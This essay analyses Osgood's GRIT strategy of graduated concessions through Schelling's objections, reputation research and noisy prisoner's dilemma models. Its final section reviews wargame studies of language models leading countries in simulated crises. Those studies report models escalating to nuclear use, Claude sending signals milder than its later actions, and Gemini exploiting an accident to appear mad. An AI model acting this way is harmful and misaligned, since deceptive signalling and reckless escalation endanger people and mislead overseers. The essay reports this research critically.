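Osgood expected persistence to convince a doubtful responder. It does help rule out a careless deceiver, but a patient one works out in advance what it would lose by making all nine concessions, and won't start if that is more than it could gain by the eventual betrayal. Completing all nine is therefore as convincing as making one concession that gives up as much. The number of steps, like the length of Gorbachev's test moratorium, matters only because it adds to the total given up. An unanswered concession is also better evidence than a reciprocated one, because reciprocation offsets a deceiver's losses.

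Osgood's ninth rule, that the initiator should keep making concessions even if the rival doesn't reciprocate, reassures a frightened rival but also makes the initiator look more likely to give way under pressure. This encourages a greedy rival, which has conceded nothing, sees the concessions continue, and may reasonably wait for more.

Schelling himself gives the reason public schedules do better against his objection. Governments make commitments that are hard to escape at short notice, so a retreat does most harm when it is sudden. He thought the Berlin Wall could have been less of an embarrassment if Washington had known beforehand that something like it might go up, planned not to oppose it, and prepared diplomatically. Likewise, if an initiator announces in February that it will take a step on 1 April, few people will see the step as a reaction to something that happened in late March.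 A schedule does not help when the responder credits the concession to pressure from earlier years, as officials in Washington did with the Soviet troop cuts of 1988. A hostile responder can also exploit the schedule. If Brask seized a ship on 30 March, Arden would have to either break its promise or seem to reward the seizure.

The retaliatory force that the initiator keeps in reserve limits the damage if a responder mistakes a concession for weakness. The responder might take a strait or a strip of border, but it can't safely take the capital. However, the force shows only that the initiator can retaliate, and the responder may still doubt that it would. The United States had a formidable nuclear force when the Berlin Wall went up. Schelling argued that the American commitment to the whole city was loose enough to interpret leniently, and that the Soviets had probably counted on this. Keeping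 the force also makes each concession less risky, so an insincere initiator could more easily make it too.

An initiator that answers hostile acts firmly shows directly that it is willing to retaliate. In the earlier calculation, the hostile responder attacks only if it puts the chance of retaliation below a third. An initiator that has answered the last few provocations promptly can probably keep that estimate above a third, whatever it concedes elsewhere. This is Osgood's best reply to Schelling, but it has two drawbacks.

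People seem to give more weight to a hostile act than to a friendly one. In a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found that mobilizing a small part of an army was enough to convince respondents of another state's hostility, but they doubted its conciliatory gestures, even a large withdrawal. If officials react the same way, Arden could undo the effect of withdrawing several battalions by sending one to answer a provocation. Officials, who have intelligence reports and careers at risk, may react more calmly than the respondents did, though Osgood expected stress to worsen their judgment.

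Reliable retaliation also makes it harder for the initiator to learn a rival's aims, because a rival that expects punishment may behave well whatever its aims are. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a formal model in which strict reciprocity creates a tradeoff between short-term cooperation and long-term trust. An initiator that retaliates reliably may get years of peace from a hostile neighbour without finding out that it is hostile. Many governments would gladly accept that, but Osgood wanted rivals to change their minds.

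Osgood also demanded that everything the initiator does fit its new policy, and this may be his strongest defence against the patient deceiver. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, dispute the usual view that a friendly manner proves nothing because any hostile state can easily keep one up. In their model, a state can reassure others simply by maintaining a cooperative outward narrative, because hiding hostile aims is itself a burden. A government that feigns goodwill while preparing for aggression has to keep its own newspapers, generals and allies in line with a story it doesn't believe. Nine identical small steps are easy for such a government, but a year in which no minister makes a threatening speech and no agency starts a threatening project might be a good deal harder. The burden should be greatest in a country with a free press and many officials who might talk, so a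 closed state will find it harder to reassure anyone in this way.

### Good faith over small things

The responder's sincerity is also in doubt. In the passage Bidgood quotes, Wheeler objects that good faith over small steps does not guarantee good faith on "other issues" where more is at stake.

Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that the initiator starts out believing there is a 0.7 chance that the responder is hostile, that a hostile responder would return nine in ten small concessions, and that the initiator doubles the size of its steps each time the responder reciprocates. After four returned concessions, the fifth step is sixteen times as large as the first, but the chance that the responder is hostile has fallen only to about 0.60. A hostile responder therefore has a strong incentive to return the first four steps and exploit the fifth.

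Wheeler's phrase "other issues" points to a further difficulty. If the initiator varies its steps, as Osgood wanted, its evidence about the other side also comes from varied fields. A neighbour that has been honest about fishermen and railway crossings has not yet shown that it will be honest about artillery. Varying the steps therefore protects the initiator's territory but means it learns about its neighbour more slowly.

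A strict reading of Osgood's third rule, on enlarging the steps, answers part of the objection. The size of the next step should depend on how much the responder gave up in its last answer, so four gestures that gave up nothing should earn only another small step. But some later step has to be the largest, and a hostile responder can wait for it.

For that reason, inspection probably has to replace trust at some point, and Osgood did intend his steps to lead to negotiations. The initiator can rely on goodwill when it risks only a radio broadcast, but it would be unwise to do so with the weapons that keep it safe, as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme showed after 1972. GRIT is easier to defend as a way to reach talks about verification than as a method for the whole of de-escalation, although its early steps then prove less about the responder than Osgood hoped.

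### Whether rivals really infer weakness

Schelling assumed that governments watch how their rivals behave in one dispute and expect the same in the next. Critics have often failed to find this in the historical record. Hitler in the 1930s, and American and British leaders facing repeated Soviet challenges over Berlin, did not discuss their opponents' past behaviour when judging whether those opponents would stand firm. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* summarizes research by another sceptic, who set out to challenge the belief that standing firm improves a state's reputation for resolve and backing down harms it. If the critics are right, the main objection to GRIT is much weaker, because a state that made a concession would lose only what it conceded.

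The critics hold that leaders judge a rival by its power and interests instead of its reputation. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo answer that the critics have misread their own evidence. Leaders can't observe interests directly, so they estimate them partly from what a rival has done before. If a state has twice given up an island without a fight, its neighbours will conclude from its conduct that it has no real interest in the island. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, a War on the Rocks article for general readers, the same scholars add that the past could influence leaders even if they never mention it in a meeting. They say that their own analysis found strong evidence that reputation matters, and that observers are much more likely to see a country as resolved if it stands firm at some cost than if it backs down.

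The argument about silence is reasonable, but it means the archives cannot provide evidence against the importance of reputation. The evidence then has to come from patterns in which states get challenged after backing down. These patterns are hard to interpret. A state may back down because it is weak, and its rivals may then challenge it for the same reason, without considering its earlier retreat.

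A reply to them in War on the Rocks accepts that a state's past behaviour probably influences potential adversaries, but rejects the simple version of the argument, in which the United States must intervene in one country in order to coerce another. That is Schelling's California argument, and it is the most doubtful part of his case. GRIT doesn't depend on it. Its two parties face each other repeatedly over related matters, and even a sceptic can accept that the record counts in that setting.

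Studies of reputation mostly concern states that stood firm or backed down in a crisis, so they offer limited evidence about Osgood's plan. A government that withdraws four batteries when there is no crisis has not backed down. Evidence that retreats invite challenges would support Osgood's advice to start early, choose where to concede and avoid conceding in the middle of a confrontation, but it would not show that volunteered concessions also invite challenges.

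In studies of volunteered concessions, the most common reaction seems to be disbelief. Kim's respondents doubted that conciliatory gestures were genuine. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, some friendly players refused to cooperate in the first round even though cooperating would have benefited them. They then learned less from a partner who had cooperated, guessing the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the players who had taken the risk. People who are too suspicious to make an offer are apparently also worse at recognizing one. Betz did find that laboratory subjects exploited a GRIT player more often than one using tit for tat, but this does not show that one concession persuades an otherwise peaceful rival to attack.

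The nuclear cases support the same conclusion. American officials in 1985 took Gorbachev's test moratorium for a publicity stunt, and Soviet officials in 1991 suspected a trick in Bush's offer. Both groups thought the initiator was cunning, and people who think a rival is cunning are unlikely to expect it to give in. The Soviet troop cuts of 1988 came closest to what Schelling feared, but even then Washington only withheld concessions of its own.

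## Forgiving strategies in repeated games with mistakes

A government can mistake a sincere offer for a trick. It can also make a hostile move that its leaders never ordered, as Brask may have done when its navy seized Arden's survey ship. Game theorists call both kinds of mistake noise. They have worked out, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, how much harm noise does, how readily a player should forgive to repair that harm, and when forgiveness starts to reward cheating. Their results are relevant to GRIT because an initiator that keeps making concessions after a hostile act is forgiving it.

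### How one mistake echoes

Suppose A and B both play tit for tat with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when one exploits the other). Each accidentally makes the wrong move once in a hundred rounds. When A first defects by mistake, B copies the defection in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. Then A defects and B cooperates. They keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake, which is as likely to leave them both defecting as both cooperating.

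If two players, A and B, both use tit for tat and sometimes make mistakes, they average 2.25 points a round in the long run instead of 3. In any round, both cooperate, only A does, only B does, or neither does. Without mistakes, each of these four outcomes leads to exactly one outcome in the next round, and no two lead to the same one. Mistakes turn cooperation into defection as often as the reverse. Over a long game, each outcome therefore occurs a quarter of the time, and A averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that A would earn the same if both players tossed coins.

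The long-run average does not depend on the error rate. One mistake in a thousand rounds leads to the same average as one in a hundred, but more slowly. At 1 percent, the pair averages about 2.90 over the first 20 rounds and 2.46 over the first 200. Noise is therefore a minor problem in a short relationship but becomes serious between neighbors who will face each other for generations.

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which submitted programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the 63 surviving programs from the second tournament working again and reran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the runs. When they added a 1 percent chance of mistakes, tit for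 tat lost first place, and cooperation across all the programs fell from 75 to 65 percent.

### How much to forgive

In 1992 the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which players sometimes made mistakes and successful strategies spread. According to the philosopher Patrick Grim, the eventual winner was "generous tit for tat", which nearly always returns cooperation and forgives some defections at random.

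Forgiving too often makes cheating pay, so there is an upper limit. Call the four payoffs T for exploiting the other player (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for being exploited (0). Nowak and Sigmund's formula for the chance of forgiving a defection is the smaller of

1 − (T − R) / (R − S) and (R − P) / (T − P).

The first expression deals with a partner who cheats once and cooperates in the next round. Cheating gains the partner T − R, or 2 points. In the next round, the partner gets 0 instead of 3 unless the generous player forgives. If the chance of forgiveness is g, the expected loss is 3(1 − g), which is at least 2 if g is no more than one third. The second expression deals with a partner who always defects. This partner gets 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g, which is below 3 if g is less than one half. The smaller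 of the two limits on g is one third.

To see how well this works with 1 percent errors, let c be the share of rounds in which a generous player cooperates. After its partner cooperates, it cooperates with probability 0.99. After its partner defects, it cooperates with probability (1/3 × 0.99) + (2/3 × 0.01), or 0.337. Two such players must have the same c, so

c = 0.99c + 0.337(1 − c), which gives c = 0.337 / 0.347 = 0.97.

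They cooperate about 97 percent of the time. With no chance of forgiving, the same equation gives 0.01 / 0.02, or 50 percent, which is the rate for ordinary tit for tat.

The one-third limit assumes that the players are certain to meet again. If each round has only a probability w of being followed by another, punishment may never come, and the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3w), which is 26 percent when w is 0.9 and 11 percent when w is 0.75. The tournament analysis in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* also recommends more generosity where there is noise and less where a match may end at any moment. The second case includes a leader who may soon leave office, because the responder can expect a successor to have forgotten the offense or to have a different policy.

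Generosity also loses points against a player that never cooperates. After the first round, tit for tat earns 1 point a round against constant defection, while the generous version averages 0.67. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, generous players succeeded only after stricter ones had driven out most of the exploiters, and the stricter ones then died out too. A GRIT initiator has to be both strict and generous, and the laboratory subjects who cooperated with a GRIT opponent had generally already seen it retaliate.

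The randomness also makes a generous player harder to exploit. Under a simpler rule, tit for two tats, a player retaliates only after two defections in a row. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, this forgives mistakes well and still resists exploitation. With the payoffs here, though, an opponent who has worked out the rule can defect every other round and earn 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4. An opponent can't time its defections this way against a player who forgives at random. Osgood's initiator is easier to exploit in this respect because it publishes its schedule.

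### Generosity, contrition and Pavlov

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generosity with two other remedies. One is a contrite version of tit for tat, in which a player that has defected by accident accepts the other's retaliation without hitting back. The other is Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0.

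The table shows how each strategy performs when both players use it and make mistakes 1 percent of the time. The last column shows what an opponent who always defects would earn against that strategy, ignoring the opening round and any mistakes.

| Strategy | Rounds before one mistake is repaired | Cooperation | Points a round | A constant defector's points a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | About 150 | 50% | 2.25 | 1 |
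| Generous tit for tat | 3 | 97% | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2 | 98% | 2.98 | 1 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 97% | 2.95 | 3 |

Contrition looks best on these figures, since it repairs mistakes fastest and gives an exploiter nothing. Wu and Axelrod's tournaments, simulations of changing populations and theoretical analysis gave more qualified results. Generosity was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrition was even better at restoring cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Wu and Axelrod also found that Pavlov was not robust.

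The last column suggests why. A Pavlov player facing constant defection alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn. That averages 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating, so the defector has no incentive to change. Nowak and Sigmund had reported Pavlov's unexpected success in their own simulations, in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). One of Pavlov's advantages is that it exploits unconditional cooperators. If a Pavlov player defects by accident and nobody punishes it, it keeps defecting. This raises its score in a population with many such cooperators and few constant defectors, but it is a poor model for a government trying to calm an enemy.

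Contrition works only if the player that made the mistake knows it, a drawback the table doesn't show. If Brask's captain really did act without orders, Brask's government can find this out, return the ship and put up with Arden's armed escorts, which ends the quarrel. But suppose Arden withdraws a battery and Brask's observers report a new one arriving. Brask responds to the report, and Arden, which knows it did nothing wrong and so has nothing to be contrite about, retaliates. Only generosity can stop this echo. Wu and Axelrod's noise consisted of errors in carrying out a choice, whereas the errors in the history of GRIT have mostly been about what the other side was doing.

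Knight and colleagues' noisy tournament also gives some reason for caution about generosity. The winner cooperated in 61 percent of its moves, less than the field's average of 65 percent, and tit for tat cooperated in 70 percent. Programs that cooperated somewhat less than their opponents tended to do better. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the trial wasn't quite fair, because the people who wrote the programs around 1980 didn't know there would be mistakes and would probably have planned for them if they had. Still, the result illustrates that the best degree of forgiveness depends on who else is playing.

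### Restarting from deadlock

The strategies above are designed mainly to keep cooperation going, whereas GRIT is for two sides that have already stopped cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players in mutual defection stay there until one errs, which takes about 50 rounds at a 1 percent error rate. Two generous players get out in just over four rounds on average, because each has a one-in-three chance of forgiving in any round. Forgiving is in effect a small unilateral concession, but the generous player makes it at random, while GRIT's concessions are planned.

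Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a strategy even closer to GRIT. Their players take turns, as governments do, and sometimes make mistakes. A player using Forgiver retaliates once against a defection and then tries cooperation again, even if the other side has defected a second time. The researchers compared every strategy that a machine with one or two internal states can play, and found that populations ended up in one of three conditions. In two of these nobody cooperated for long, either because everyone always defected or because everyone punished a single defection forever. In the third, Forgiver dominated an alliance of cooperative strategies.

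Forgiver fails if cooperation isn't valuable enough, because exploiters then profit from its forgiveness. Zagorsky and colleagues found that it also fails when exploiters already dominate the population, however valuable cooperation is. The payoffs used here are borderline when both sides move at once, because a constant defector alternately gets 5 and 1 from Forgiver, which averages to the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. It gets the same from a GRIT initiator who answers each betrayal with a single defection.

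Otto Borufsen's entry in Axelrod's second tournament handled this problem more cautiously. It played much like tit for tat but had routines for escaping mutual defection and alternating defections. Every 25 moves it also checked how often its opponent had cooperated, and it switched to defecting if the opponent seemed random or mostly hostile. It came third in that tournament. In Knight and colleagues' reruns without noise, it won 31 percent of the time, second only to tit for tat. With noise it came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Osgood's rules include a routine for escaping deadlock but no such regular check on the opponent.

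An initiator can use the payoffs to estimate roughly when to give up. The initiator loses 1 point each time the other side ignores an offer, but gets 3 points a round instead of 1 once an offer succeeds. It would therefore lose 3 points on three ignored offers and gain 40 points from 20 rounds of restored cooperation. Making the three offers is worthwhile if the chance that they will work is greater than 3/40, or 7.5 percent.

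| Offers the initiator will make | 5 rounds left | 20 rounds left | 100 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 25% | 5% |

These thresholds are low enough to make a strong case for at least trying, but they depend on the length of a round. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, treats a round as the time a player needs to see a change in the other's conduct and respond. In an arms race that might be an annual budget cycle, so twenty rounds would take twenty years. A president with five years left in office who counts only those years would need a 30 percent chance of success to justify three offers, rather than 7.5 percent.

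The chance of success also falls each time the responder ignores an offer. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is willing to reciprocate at all, and that a willing B answers any one offer half the time. The first offer then has a 15 percent chance of success, the second about 9 percent, the third 5, the fourth 2.5 and the fifth 1.3. With about 20 rounds left, one more offer needs a 2.5 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, so A should stop after the fourth. With 200 rounds left, the threshold falls to 0.25 percent, but A should still stop after the seventh. On these assumptions, the persistence Osgood asked for is reasonable for a handful of offers but not indefinitely.

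B has a reason to hold out, because it gets 5 points for each offer it ignores and only 3 for each one it answers. If B knows that A will make exactly three offers, its best plan is to ignore two and answer the third. This earns B 4 points more than answering all three would, and leaves A with nothing for two rounds. An initiator should therefore not reveal when it will stop. Osgood's vague "considerable period" would conceal this, although he doesn't seem to have left it vague for that reason.

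### Steps that grow

Players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect, so they cannot make small concessions. Roberts and Sherratt (1998), in *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment*, let players choose how much to give. Their strategy, "raise the stakes", starts with a small gift and increases it as long as the partner matches it. If the partner gives less, the player cuts its own gift to the same amount.

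Suppose that each gift is worth twice as much to the person who receives it as to the giver, and that both players start at 1 and raise by 1 each round. After ten rounds, each is giving 10 and has gained 55. A player whose partner gives nothing stops after losing 1, instead of the 10 it would have lost by opening with a gift of 10. Raising the gifts gradually limits what a trusting player can lose to a stranger, which was also Osgood's reason for graduated steps.

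People seem to behave like this without instruction. In *The development of cooperative relationships*, subjects decided how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each gift. Subjects gave more over the rounds, whether their partner was another subject or an accomplice of the experimenters who returned whatever they gave. They also tended strongly to match changes in their partner's gifts. But the accomplice never cheated, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a partner who gave slightly less each time.

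Roberts and Sherratt called this subtler kind of cheating short-changing and believed that raise the stakes could withstand it. Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli replied that over many generations the strategy evolves into defection. If A gives 10 and B gives 9, B gains 11 and A gains 8. Players like B therefore multiply, until most of the population gives 9 and a player who gives 8 has the advantage. Each change is too small to provoke a breakdown, but together they reduce the gifts to almost nothing. Doebeli and Knowlton (1998), in *The evolution of interspecific mutualisms*, had found the same for tit for tat between species. When the amounts could vary, the amount exchanged evolved to zero, unless a larger investment in a partner brought larger returns and neighbors interacted mostly with each other. With Killingback, in *Variable investment, the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, and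 the origin of cooperation* (1999), they still argued that cooperation probably begins with modest help that gradually increases.

The evolutionary argument does not carry over directly, because governments don't reproduce by outscoring their neighbors, but they still have an incentive to give slightly less than they receive. GRIT is more exposed to this incentive than the raise-the-stakes strategy, because Osgood allowed the responder to answer with a different kind of act. When both players give money, anyone can see that 9 is less than 10. Nobody can say whether reopening a railway crossing is 90 percent as large a concession as releasing twelve fishermen, so Arden could get less than it gives for years without being sure of it.

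The economist Joel Watson gave a different reason for starting small, that it exposes bad partners. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), two partners who are unsure of each other jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, a later study of the same partnership, he looked for the arrangements that serve the partners best. In these, the stakes generally start small and grow, and partners quickly reveal whether they are good or bad. Two good partners can reach cooperation however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

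The stakes must grow slowly enough that a bad partner betrays early, while little is at risk. Suppose the partner values a gain in the next round at only 40 percent of the same gain now. With the usual payoffs, betraying now earns it 4 more than deadlock would. Cooperating now and betraying in the next round earns it 2 more than deadlock now, plus a later gain worth 1.6 (0.4 × 4) times the factor by which the stake grows. The two plans are equal when the stake grows by 25 percent. If the stake grows more slowly, the partner betrays at once. If the stake doubles each round, the partner cooperates until the stake is largest and then betrays.

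Wheeler's objection, that good faith over small things proves little about large ones, is therefore strongest when the initiator raises the stakes quickly. Osgood's third rule does not say how fast the steps should grow. Slow growth has a drawback, because two good partners spend longer at low stakes than they need to. The partners in Watson's model can also agree on the stakes, whereas a GRIT initiator sets the size of its own steps and can only hope that the responder's will grow to match.

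### What the games leave out

The players in these games cannot talk, which matters most for threats. In Axelrod's second tournament, the program that punished a single defection forever came 52nd out of 62, the worst of the 39 that never defected first. Axelrod explains that it could not communicate its threat in advance, so opponents that tried an occasional defection learned about it too late. A GRIT initiator avoids that problem by announcing its measured response beforehand. Announcements also reduce mistakes, because they make a step harder to misread.

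*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* models apologies as payments. Players make agreements, and a player who defects can pay the other to make amends. Cooperators do better than players who break their agreements only if the payment is larger than the cost of cooperating. If it is smaller, a player can keep defecting and buy forgiveness each time. Brask's apology for the seized ship should therefore cost it more than the ship was worth.

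The games also have no audience. An initiator in the games loses only 1 point when an offer goes unanswered, but a real initiator has voters, allies and other rivals watching. If it loses a further 4 points in its dealings with them for each ignored offer, it loses 15 points over three offers instead of 3. With 20 rounds left, the chance of success needed to justify the offers rises from 7.5 percent to 37.5 percent. An audience can also help the initiator if the responder is embarrassed to be seen ignoring an offer.

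Finally, both players in the game know the payoffs, and the recommended amount of forgiveness depends heavily on them. If exploiting the initiator is worth 5.5 to the responder instead of 5, the limit on forgiveness falls from one third to one sixth. If it is worth 4, the limit rises to two thirds. No government knows its rival's payoffs that precisely, and it may even be wrong about which game it is in. Reagan's officials may have preferred both countries testing to neither testing. If so, no amount of forgiveness could have brought about a joint halt.

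## Language models in simulated international crises

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user gives it. Researchers can't work out how readily it forgives by reading a set of rules, as they can with the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, so they have to put it in a conflict and watch whether it makes conciliatory moves. Since 2024 several groups have asked models to lead countries in simulated crises. The models escalated in most of these games, and in one tournament no model made a listed concession in more than 300 turns, though the tournament's rules and prompts probably explain much of that result.

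Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) began this line of work with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In their wargame, eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for fourteen days, choosing daily from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in games that began with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none lowered tension during a game. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive. It was the only model whose developers had not trained it with human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like those that scored well.

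Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models may have escalated because of their training texts. Scholars of international relations write much more about how countries escalate than about how they calm down, so a model trained on their work gets more examples of escalation. This explanation is plausible, but the wargame did not test it.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states against each other. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962. One has the larger nuclear arsenal and a young president who worries about his image. The other has the larger army and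 an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. The two leaders are recognizably Kennedy and Khrushchev, shortly before their exchange of concessions in 1963.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw verbal descriptions of the options but not their numbers.

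| Group | Options | Hidden values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | 8 | −95 to −5 | Symbolic gestures of restraint, a ceasefire proposal, complete surrender |
| Status quo | 1 | 0 | Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions |
| Conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | A formal protest, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Announcing that nuclear use is under consideration, a test explosion, one tactical strike |
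| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes, a threat to destroy cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | An attack on the capital and population centers |

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn maximum. In the other twelve, the prompt set a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory when the limit was reached won.

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. Without a deadline, its median peak escalation was 175, the value for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With one, the median rose to 900, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with deadlines.

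Game theory predicts some change of this kind, because nobody can return a favor after the last round. But Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories that came with them. The open-ended games concerned alliances and rising powers. The prompt for one deadline game included the claim that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate", and in another, defeat meant the end of the government. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the story as much as to the deadline.

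### The eight options that no model used

No model ever chose any of the eight de-escalatory options, which included a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest action any model took was returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or about 7 percent. Models de-escalated only by being less aggressive than before. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming." He also counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent stepped down on the next turn after only 27 percent of them.

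The count may overstate how rigid the models were. A government that invades its neighbor and then withdraws all its forces has made a real concession, larger than Osgood would advise as a first step. The withdrawal scores zero on the ladder because it restores the situation before the crisis. Some of the 45 choices may have been withdrawals of this kind, though others came at the start of a game, when there was nothing to withdraw.

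Payne offers two explanations. Models may learn from training to escalate but not to capitulate, or they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation, whatever their material position. Some transcripts fit the second explanation. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." It then chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. Schelling used the same argument for holding West Berlin, but he did not take it nearly as far.

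### Rules that favored the higher move

The game also gave the models reasons not to concede. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ended the game. Suppose the gap is calculated from the hidden values and the opponent is at 175. If a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons (125), the gap is 50. If it returns its forces to their pre-crisis positions, the gap is 175. If it proposes a ceasefire (−15), the gap is 190, so it loses almost four times as much territory as it would with the nuclear announcement.

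A more basic problem is that the two sides had little to gain from cooperating. A GRIT initiator offers mutual cooperation, but in this tournament any territory one side gained the other lost, and mutual restraint only spared both some troops and weapons. Payne likens the simultaneous moves to those of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players in both games are uncertain what the other will do, but the payoffs are different. A model that understood the rules and never conceded may simply have been playing well. GPT-5.2 justified one late escalation by noting that "we are currently losing on the only victory metric (territory)."

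The prompts also discouraged concessions. In the alliance scenario, both leaders read that "backing down or appearing weak" would make their allies reconsider their commitments. In the scenarios about rising powers, the established power read that backing down would bring challenges around the world. Scholars still dispute whether concessions look weak, but the scenarios included it as a fact.

Payne defends the historical framing by arguing that the material cannot have dictated the models' choices, because the three models behaved very differently when given the same material. This is a fair answer for the behavior that varied, but none of the models made concessions, and something they shared, such as the rules and the prompts, is an obvious candidate for the cause.

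The ladder also has few options suited to Osgood's method. Only two or three of the eight de-escalatory options are small steps, and the rest run from abandoning outposts to surrender. Nearly all of them concern the armies in dispute, so a leader cannot make concessions such as ending radio jamming or releasing fishermen. An opponent saw each signal only on the following turn, together with the action it referred to, so the signal could not serve as advance notice.

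### What happened to restraint

One game suggests how a concession might have fared. Claude's prompt warned of an imminent nuclear attack, but Claude doubted the intelligence and opened at zero escalation. Gemini responded by de-escalating. An initiator following Osgood would then have made a larger concession, but Claude gradually increased the pressure and won.

GPT-5.2 gained nothing from its restraint in the open-ended games. Its opponents rated it as highly credible, meaning they expected it to do what it said, and because it usually held back, they escalated. Restraint was stable when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, because both sides practiced it. Neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and after 40 turns the balance of territory had moved by less than half a point.

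Claude's record illustrates Wheeler's objection about good faith over small matters. At the lower levels of the ladder, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. In the middle range, between 200 and 500, its actions went beyond its signals 70 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as a deliberate effort to build trust and then abuse it. An honest model that overreacted under pressure would produce much the same counts, so they do not show that the pattern was deliberate.

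The games also tested how models handled accidents. At nuclear levels, each action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally rising one to three rungs, and only the side responsible learned that it was an accident. That side could have publicly admitted the accident and accepted the reply, as a contrite player would. In several transcripts that Payne quotes, the models did the opposite. After one accident, Gemini planned to use the impression of madness "to solidify my territorial gains." Contrition would have helped little, though, because there was hardly any cooperation to restore.

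### Changing a setting or a sentence

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed how easily such behavior can change. They rebuilt the wargame of Rivera and colleagues, using only the calm starting point and one small model, Mistral-7B, which had less safety training than most. In some versions they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and in others they added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. They ran each version ten times and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

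| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Added request to plan how to balance aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Added request to plan ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The lowest temperature and the request to plan de-escalation each reduced violent escalation by over 80 percent and produced more conciliatory actions than in the original games. Tension still rose somewhat over the fourteen days in these versions. Nuclear attacks fell to zero with the de-escalation request, but there had been only about six across the ten original games.

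The temperature result is better evidence of what models do unprompted, because the instructions stayed the same. It suggests that many of the violent moves were improbable choices that a more random setting allowed. In a game with eight countries, one such move becomes part of the history that the other seven respond to, much as a single mistake sets off repeated retaliation between two players using tit for tat.

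The research summary included a reminder that adversaries may find offensive weapons threatening and may misread the model's actions. This reminder, which is close to Osgood's diagnosis, made little difference, but asking the model to work out ways to de-escalate before it acted made a large difference. Claude behaved similarly in Payne's tournament. On the turn when it expressed worry about rivals worldwide and chose nuclear strikes, it had also described the game as "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral," so it could evidently describe a spiral without trying to leave it.

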